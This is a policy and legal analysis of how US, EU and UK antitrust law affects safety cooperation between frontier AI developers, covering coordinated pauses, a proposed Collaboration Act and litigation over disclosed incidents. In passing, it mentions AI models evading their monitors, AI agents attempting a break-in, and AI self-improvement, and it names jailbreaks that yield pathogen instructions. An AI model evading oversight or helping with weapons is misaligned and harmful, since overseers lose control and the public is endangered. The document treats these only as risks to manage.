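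### How a pause becomes proof of an agreement

The most detailed plan for agreed delays is "coordinated pausing", which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

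Suppose developer A finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Developers B and C are training similar models and have found nothing wrong so far. The scheme is useful only if B and C stop too, since otherwise A loses customers and B or C releases a model with the same dangerous capability a few weeks later. Alaga and Schuett describe three ways to arrange a joint pause without a new law.

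| Version | Why B and C would stop | What a plaintiff could use as proof of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Very little, if each company really decides alone |
| Mutual auditor | Each has promised the same auditor that it will | The matching contracts, and evidence that each company knew about the others |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised each other | The agreement itself |

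A voluntary pause is the legally safest kind and the least likely to work. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, but no developer did. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said in 2026 that it expected the company to slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, the Institute also said a credible pause would need a trigger, a condition for ending it, and somebody to settle disputes.

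A written trigger, inspections and a penalty for restarting early are sensible terms for a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. To win under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff needs to show that the companies made a commitment, and what it was. A written trigger shows both. Inspections show that the companies expected each other to comply, and a penalty for restarting early shows that they regarded the promise as binding. The companies could make the terms vaguer to reduce the legal risk, but then each would have less reason to believe that the others had stopped.

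In the auditor version, B and C never promise each other anything, but a court could still find that they had agreed. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to stop selling certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker was reluctant to give up the sales unless its competitors did the same, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. An AI auditor would have a better motive, but if each developer signed only because the others were signing, the structure would be much the same. Felstead considers the auditor version more defensible than a direct agreement. That seems right, mainly because an independent auditor with published criteria would have no interest in reducing competition.

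Alaga and Schuett also consider a fourth version, in which the law requires the pause. That would remove most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone. Informal encouragement from officials would not have the same effect. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices.

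### Is antitrust law or rivalry keeping developers apart?

The best evidence that antitrust law discourages safety cooperation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", as quoted by Just Security.

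Meserole's testimony is much better evidence than anonymous reports of worried lawyers, because he is a named witness who describes a specific conversation that did not happen and gives a legal reason for it. Rivalry also explains this failure to cooperate less well than it explains most others, since all the members lose when a foreign company copies their models and so share an interest in stopping it. But Meserole represents companies that would gain from an exemption, and countering distillation protects their revenue as well as the public. His testimony shows that the law probably deterred a useful discussion, though that discussion would have been partly about business.

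In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this as an example of cross-testing. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

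The tests between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models that were already public. An antitrust lawyer would have advised this, because access to unreleased models reveals future products. But with or without antitrust law, a company has a commercial reason not to show a competitor its next model. Relations between the two companies were also already poor. Wired reported that summer that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Rivalry seems the better explanation for the limit, and antitrust law did not prevent the tests.

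Most of the remaining evidence is second-hand. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. The article's writers have a stake in the issue, since their institute drafted a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the Collaboration Act. They acknowledge that competition and "personal rivalries" may also matter. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) gives more weight to the rivalries, noting that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants no part in a cartel of AI companies.

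Some lawyers also think the companies are too cautious. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than discussion of waivers implies, and that existing arrangements protect them to different degrees. This argument is most convincing for flaw reports and tests of released models.

### Amodei's essay and the lawsuit

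On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a badly aligned group of AI agents would attempt. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. As a second, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he thought that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of the conversations this required.

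Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In an interview with Fortune, he suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon and urged companies to put competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, also responded favourably, according to Karpf.

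Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. He added that pacing was not the same as stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). On 15 September Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the subject as steps to address AI safety, so antitrust law had not prevented the three companies from discussing those steps.

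On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

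The complaint has an unusual factual basis. Stan reports that it relies only on press reports and executives' public statements, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. In the plaintiffs' account, the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to.

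A 1939 Supreme Court case gives the plaintiffs some support. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and demanded minimum ticket prices. The distributors complied, and the court held that competitors who knowingly join a plan can be conspirators even if they never discuss it among themselves. But in that case the distributors had carried out specific demands. In 2007 the court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough.

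Amodei and Altman agreed in public that the industry should slow down, but they did not publicly agree on how much, from when, or which model to delay. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private cooperation, but the companies could have spent those weeks comparing security measures. The plaintiffs also need to show that they lost something. Anthropic released another model, Fable 5.2, in November, so a judge might reasonably ask what the subscribers would have received without a slowdown. The case looks weak on the public evidence, unless a court lets the plaintiffs obtain internal documents that show a firmer commitment.

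The companies can also argue that the Constitution protects part of what they did. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This would be a good defence if the four companies only lobbied for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, but it would not cover a slowdown they arranged themselves while they waited for the law.

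The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, executives who think a safety project needs legal permission will be better off not asking for it in public. By early December, no ruling had become public.

### Officials were not sympathetic

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was the first official to react. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he told an audience at Georgetown University on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion and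 did not name Anthropic.

The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had proposed a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Ferguson's objection is much stronger against the broad version, because a company gains a lot of protection from new competitors if it may agree with its rivals on when to release products, and little if it may only discuss dangerous test results with them.

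Under the FTC Act, the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, which private plaintiffs cannot do. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a competitor how the two could end a price war. There is no sign that the FTC plans to treat Amodei's essay this way, and a public argument for regulation is very different from a proposal on prices. But the case could matter to an executive who writes "we will slow down if they do."

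### Anthropic's delay in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic had promised its competitors nothing and made none of its steps conditional on what they did, so it had no reason to hesitate over section 1 of the Sherman Act.

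Amodei hopes competitors will copy good practices because employees and customers prefer companies that have them. If OpenAI announced its own six-week delay next month, that would still be legal as long as OpenAI decided independently. A plaintiff would probably cite the two announcements together, so each company would want a record of its own safety reasons for the delay.

The disadvantage of acting alone is that a company can delay only as long as its competitive position allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A coordinated delay could postpone them for longer, but the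 group's main objection would still apply, because Chinese developers would continue.

### European and British law

European competition law bans much the same conduct but gives companies a better chance to justify it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition between the companies.

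Any agreement can in principle qualify for this exception, even one to limit output, so Europe has no exact equivalent of the American per se rule. Agreements to limit output rarely qualify in practice, but the European Commission exempted one in a decision published in 2000. Washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models, which reduced consumers' choice and removed some of the cheapest machines. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who also saved on electricity.

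This is probably the most helpful precedent anywhere for developers who want to agree not to release a dangerous kind of model. They would still have difficulty with the second condition. The Commission normally looks for benefits to the customers who bear the cost. It could measure a household's electricity savings, but nobody can measure with similar confidence how much a subscriber benefits from a lower chance of catastrophe. The fourth condition would be easier to meet if the developers kept competing on everything except the dangerous capability.

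In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies had held technical meetings on the subject and reached an understanding not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, though they all had the technology to do so. The Commission told them that some of their work on common technical standards was acceptable. The lesson for AI developers is that a shared minimum standard carries much less antitrust risk than an understanding that nobody will exceed it.

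European law also defines coordination more broadly. A concerted practice needs no firm commitment, and a single meeting where competitors exchange sensitive plans can be enough. Public announcements can also draw scrutiny. In 2016 fourteen container shipping companies promised to change how they published planned price increases, after the European Commission worried that they were signalling to one another. A series of announcements about slower AI development could raise a similar concern, though safety announcements at least give the public information it needs.

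Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei's American waiver would not apply in Europe, where there is "nobody to ask" for one. This is mostly right. Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and request an exemption, as the washing-machine makers did. Now they must judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions. They can still ask for an informal guidance letter on a new question, but it does not bind courts. If they judge wrongly, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and private plaintiffs can recover their actual loss, but not triple damages.

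The EU has a separate exemption for joint research. Its rationale, as quoted by Felstead, is that cooperation promotes progress when companies contribute complementary skills. The exemption could help two small developers build a safety test together. It is less useful to the largest developers, because competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. It also excludes agreements to limit output.

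The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has nearly the same prohibition and the same four conditions, but the Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements is unusually generous about climate change, counting the benefits to all British consumers, including people who never buy the product. The authority also promises not to fine companies that discuss an agreement with it beforehand and follow its advice. The guidance does not cover AI, but a similar approach could help safety cooperation and would suit risks that fall on everyone.

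British companies can also ask the business secretary to exclude an agreement from the prohibition on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used this power in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic, and they could use it for AI safety without a new statute. But such an order only affects British law. Four American companies that relied on it to delay a model's release worldwide would still need a defence in Brussels and in federal court in California.

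## Which antitrust exemptions exist or are proposed?

American AI developers have no general antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. A 2015 law protects companies that warn each other about cyber threats, and several older procedures reduce the penalties or the uncertainty for particular joint projects. The Collaboration Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would protect flaw reports and agreed delays. Most antitrust experts who answered a poll in November preferred official guidance to a new exemption.

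### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once hesitated to warn competitors about computer attacks because they worried about antitrust law, much as AI developers do now. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that lawyers had advised some companies that such warnings might raise antitrust concerns. That April the agencies jointly stated that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as Just Security recounts.

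The statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and companies remained uncertain. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what companies could legally do, but it made the rules far clearer.

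The 2015 law also removes other legal obstacles. It permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides privacy statutes such as the Stored Communications Act. Courts must promptly dismiss suits over sharing that followed the law's rules. Information a company gives the government is exempt from public-records requests, and regulators can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. Before sharing information, a company must review it and remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

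Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that AI developers could already rely on this law. According to Just Security, it does not cover the current risks. Whether it applies probably depends on the flaw. An attack that tricks an AI agent into leaking a customer's files threatens a computer system, so the law fits. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen may fall outside the law, because every computer still works normally. Distillation is harder to classify. The law excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms, so a developer would want evidence of something more, such as stolen logins.

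The law has also been unreliable because Congress gave it an expiry date. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the government shut down. A stopgap funding law revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and legislators left a longer renewal out of that year's defence bill, according to MeriTalk. Another funding law then extended it to 30 September 2026. It is in force today only if Congress has extended it again, so a company should confirm that before relying on it. Renewals of a few months at a time make it hard for a safety team to build a permanent warning system that depends on the law.

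An exemption does not guarantee that companies will share more. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system for exchanging threat data under the 2015 law, and its inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume had fallen by 93% in two years. That figure covers only sharing through the government, so companies may have been warning each other directly.

### Existing routes for AI developers

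AI developers can already use several procedures that Congress and the agencies created for other industries.

| Route | What it offers | Usual time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a research venture | Actual damages instead of triple damages | No approval needed | Agreements to limit output |
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Often months | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
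| FTC advisory opinion | A similar statement from the Commission or its staff | Often months | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Standards body | Lower damages for the body itself | Often years to write a standard | The companies taking part get no such protection |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence to antitrust claims | Months | The government has to sponsor it |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would help a joint testing project the most. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, even for claims under state law. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the earlier example of subscribers who lost $240 million, notification would save the companies $480 million.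 MLCommons, an industry group that publishes tests of AI models, including a safety test, has filed under this Act.

The Act would not have helped in that example, however, because the subscribers' loss came from a slowdown and, as Felstead points out, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most agreements that restrict the participants' other research, so it would not cover a promise to stop training a model. Felstead suggests an amendment to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Just Security raises a more practical problem. Companies are expected to notify the agencies of a formal venture under the Act, but an engineer who finds a serious flaw wants to phone a competitor right away and may have no contract that covers the call.

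A business review letter suits a continuing programme better than an emergency. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department published one in 2014 for a company that wanted to run a platform for sharing information about cyber threats. A letter covers only the facts the companies submitted, and the department can later change its position. FTC advisory opinions work similarly, although a staff opinion does not bind the commissioners.

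These procedures can be quick. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Within weeks, the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical distributors to work together on supplying masks and gowns. The department could make the same promise for AI safety without new legislation. Seven days would be too long for some flaws, but quick enough for most decisions about testing a model or setting up a reporting channel.

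A 2004 law extended the research statute's protections to standards bodies, which can write common evaluations. The law does not extend those protections to participating companies, so a developer that uses a standard to exclude a competitor still risks triple damages.

The Defense Production Act lets the government bring competitors together in a "voluntary agreement" for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, if the attorney general has first found that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies in 2020, but the agreement did not take effect until August. Such an agreement might suit a plan to give cyber defenders early access to models that can find software flaws, but it would not help developers who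 want to act when the government does not.

### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

Until 2024, companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two agencies had published in 2000. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they contained "safety zones" for projects the agencies would normally not challenge. Joint research qualified if at least three other independent efforts could have competed with it. Two frontier developers working together on safety research might have met that test, but the five largest together probably would not have. The zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

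The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later case law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain.

Several respondents asked for guidance on AI security. Just Security lists the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, individual scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center, and the Law Reform Institute, which is its own writers' organisation. Their agreement is more persuasive than the companies' own requests because none of them is a frontier developer and some are free-market groups that seldom ask for more government involvement. The Trump administration had also pledged in April to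 help companies coordinate against distillation.

The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security's article appeared in the summer, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still recommending that they issue some. Useful guidance could be short. It could state that the agencies will not challenge companies for sharing technical reports of dangerous flaws, list what those reports should leave out, and give a contact for urgent questions.

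### The Collaboration Act

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* takes much of its structure from the 2015 law. It begins by listing six dangers, and it would protect companies only for cooperating on those.

| Covered risk | Cooperation it could protect |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Warning competitors about accounts used for distillation |
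| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Sharing a jailbreak that produces pathogen instructions |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | Comparing tests of attacks on water systems |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, restrict or shut it down | Reporting that a model evaded its monitor |
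| AI improves itself or other AI, creating a substantial risk of one of the dangers above | Agreeing limits on automated AI research |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | Describing an attempt to steal model weights |

The list omits many problems that safety teams work on. Two developers comparing how their chatbots answer suicidal users, or how often their image models produce abuse images, would still be subject to ordinary antitrust law. The first risk may also not cover private Chinese companies, because they are not obviously under the government's control. Developers sharing warnings about such a company might instead rely on the last risk, since the bill counts systematically querying a model to copy it as unauthorised access.

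The bill would protect two activities. Companies could exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, related to a covered risk. To reduce such a risk, they could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. Before starting a delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for a reply.

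Both activities must have the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

The bill's exemption is an affirmative defence, so each company that is sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. The 2015 law on which the bill is modelled does not put this burden on companies, so the bill protects them less.

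The bill states that its exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The 2015 law has a similar list that also names customer lists and future competitive plans. Because the bill omits those two items, companies have some room to argue that a discussion of launch dates is protected. The bill's list does not apply to the exemption for delays, so only the exclusive-purpose test would stop companies from attaching a price agreement to a delay.

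The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. It could get one if the companies failed to prove their defence. It could also get one against companies acting in good faith if it showed that their plan was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 law, which includes state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with federal law, so the exemption would probably block most state antitrust claims too. If the 2015 law has expired, a court would probably still apply its definition, but Congress could avoid the question by copying the definition into the bill.

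### Sharing a flaw report under the bill

Suppose an engineer at developer A finds a jailbreak that gets A's model to guide a novice through making a pathogen. She suspects it also works on developer B's model, so she sends B the prompts and a classifier that blocks them. Both companies could use the exemption, because biological weapons are on its list, it requires no notice, and the report has no commercial purpose.

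B would lose its protection if it gave the report to its sales team to show customers that A's model was unsafe. A would keep its protection, because the conditions on using the information apply to the company that receives it. If A's engineer added that A planned to launch its next model in March, a plaintiff could argue that the message had a second purpose, though one stray sentence might count as insubstantial.

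The antitrust risk in this case was already low. The bill would mainly help by letting A's lawyers approve such reports in advance instead of reviewing each one. It covers only antitrust law, so it would not solve the engineer's other legal problems. If she copied the prompts from a customer's account, privacy law might still forbid her to send them. If B's specialist were a British citizen, the engineer might need an export licence.

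### A 60-day delay under the bill

Suppose companies A, B and C have each trained a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. They agree to hold back all three models for 60 days while the software's makers fix the flaws. Today this agreement might be illegal per se. Under the bill, the companies could notify the Justice Department and begin the delay the same day.

Their motives would be the main problem. Suppose A's model was ready but B needed another seven weeks, and an executive at B wrote in an email that the delay would let B catch up. A plaintiff would argue that B had a substantial second purpose. The bill requires each company to prove its own good faith, but it protects only agreements made for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. A court would have to decide whether B's motive removed the protection from A and C as well. If it did, A could have to pay the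 whole award even though it had never seen the email.

The companies might also spend years in court before winning. A judge can usually dismiss a case early only if the complaint itself is inadequate, and determining purpose requires internal documents and witnesses. The Justice Department could not release the notice to a plaintiff, but the plaintiff could demand that A hand over its copy.

The attorney general might also object that withholding these models could leave hospitals less safe, because the hospitals' own security teams could use them to find flaws. This risk would be greater if a comparable Chinese model was a month from release. The companies could reduce it by giving defenders access during the 60 days.

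The bill doesn't limit delays to 60 days. The companies could agree to a two-year delay, or repeatedly renew a short one, and the public might not learn why the models were late. Just Security's writers, whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, consider it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the exemption. That seems right for flaw reports. For delays, Congress could add a time limit, require a public summary once the danger has passed, and extend the ban on price-fixing to cover them.

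### Where the bill stands

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, drafted an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) gave the attorney general and the FTC more control. Companies planning a delay had to notify both, and would lose the exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. The amendment protected only exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating a delay, and did not mention the agreement to delay. The July bill expressly covers agreements and leaves disputes about good faith to a court.

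Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote rather than rejecting it (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 801*, 2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

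Ten days after submitting their amendment, Schiff and Banks introduced the Collaboration Act separately, and Latta introduced it in the House. Five other Republicans and four Democrats had cosponsored the House version by late July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) records. By early December there was no public sign that either chamber had passed the bill. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it has become law.

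### The case against an exemption

Some critics are suspicious of the companies' request for an exemption. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies announce they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products" and then ask for immunity from the laws against collusion. In her view, their requests for their own regulator and for relief from state laws follow the same pattern. Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, think companies can structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington provides better leadership.

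Teachout's objection is persuasive against companies that want to be excused from responsibility. A developer that thinks its own model is too dangerous can hold it back without asking anyone. But her objection doesn't address cases where a developer finds a flaw in a competitor's model, or achieves little by holding back its own model because competitors release the same capability a week later.

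Professions have often used safety to justify excluding competitors. For years the American Medical Association told doctors not to work with chiropractors, partly on the grounds that this protected patients. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the association had organised an illegal boycott. A North Carolina board made up mostly of dentists later ordered beauticians and others to stop whitening teeth. The board cited its duty to protect the public, but most of the dentists who had complained to it were worried about the beauticians' lower prices. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law.

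Both groups could have sent the Justice Department a notice describing a health risk, and some of their members were probably sincere. So the bill has good reason to make companies prove their purpose, even though that burden makes the exemption less useful to honest developers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needed special protection. The most common answer was that companies don't need an exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend guidance more easily. Only one published answer clearly allowed for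 the possibility of an exemption.

The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not publish a count of their answers. Its question was also about slowing down, the hardest kind of cooperation to defend. Some of the same experts might accept an exemption for flaw reports, since companies would still compete just as hard.

Guidance does not fully replace an exemption, because state attorneys general can still sue, as can private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The same weakness led Congress to legislate in 2015. Guidance also can't change Supreme Court rulings. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the Court's ruling against the engineers' society.

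Agency guidance would probably be enough to start with for flaw reports and tests of released models. The antitrust risk is low, a court would probably agree with the agencies, and the agencies could publish the guidance within weeks. Guidance would offer little protection for agreed delays, because the companies would still owe triple damages to anyone who persuaded a court that the delay was illegal per se.

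### A legal duty to stop

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to stop instead of allowing them to agree to stop. Suppose a statute said that no developer may release a model that fails a government test for biological danger until the government has approved its safeguards. A's model fails, so A stops. The government also tests B's and C's models, and each developer stops if its own model fails. Because the developers haven't made an agreement, they don't have to prove an exclusive purpose.

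One of the Chamber's experts preferred advance regulation of this kind to an exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to remove the risks themselves. Unlike an exemption, a duty would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause.

A state could impose such a duty too. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the Sherman Act does not stop a state from limiting competition as its own policy. But the state has to make the important decisions or closely supervise whoever does. The North Carolina dentists failed this test because they regulated their own market without such supervision. A California law that let a committee of AI companies decide when everyone must pause would probably fail for the same reason.

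A duty has disadvantages. Legislators would need to define the danger in advance, and a new danger might not fit their definition. An agency could set the threshold badly, or set it where the largest companies wanted it. Developers would also have a reason to avoid tests that might trigger the duty, unless the government ran the tests or required them. And if the statute required a 60-day pause and the companies agreed to extend it to 90 days, they would need an antitrust defence for the extra 30.

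## Does fear of lawsuits discourage disclosing incidents?

AI developers have disclosed serious incidents despite the risk of lawsuits, and private plaintiffs and state officials have since cited those disclosures in court. Fear of lawsuits therefore does not reliably keep incidents secret. It probably has more effect on what companies write down, who may read it and how much detail they release, but the best evidence for this comes from computer security, cars and medicine rather than AI.

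### From a test report to a jury

Suppose that in March a red-teamer at an AI developer plays a suicidal user in 200 long conversations with a new model. The model gives dangerous advice in 14 of them. Her report recommends delaying the launch by three weeks, but a vice-president launches the model on schedule. In July a user kills himself after similar conversations with it, and his parents sue for themselves and for his estate.

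The developer must stop deleting relevant documents once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before trial, in the stage called discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. The parents can obtain nearly anything relevant that isn't privileged, within reason. They don't need to know that the March report exists, because a request for all tests of how the model handles self-harm would cover it and the emails about it.

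Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. The federal rules make an exception for an opponent's statements, including what its employees say about their work. The jury can therefore treat "14 of 200" as the developer's admission. California's rule on employees' statements is narrower, but the parents could still use the report there to show that the company had received a warning.

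That warning matters because negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. With the report, the parents can show that the developer foresaw the danger, instead of having to prove that it should have. They can also ask for punitive damages, which California allows when a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that a defendant consciously disregarded people's safety. A company owes these only if someone senior was involved, so the vice-president's reply to the report may help the parents' case more than the report itself. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, relying partly on Ford's own crash tests.

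A company that cared only about legal costs might decide not to test. Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of causing a death, for which a jury would award $10 million, so the expected cost is $1 million. Testing and repairs reduce the chance to 4%, but if someone dies anyway, the test report raises the award to $30 million. The expected cost is then $1.2 million, so the company saves money by not testing, although testing would prevent more than half of the deaths. If the report raised the award only to $20 million, the expected cost would be $800,000 and testing would save money. The lower award seems more realistic for a company that acted on its report, because juries are angered mainly by companies that did nothing. A jury may also punish a company for never having tested.

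### What the law already shields

In August the developer retrains the model, and a repeat of the test finds one failure in 200. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the parents from using the retraining to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault. The parents may still use the retraining for another purpose, such as answering a claim that no repair was possible.

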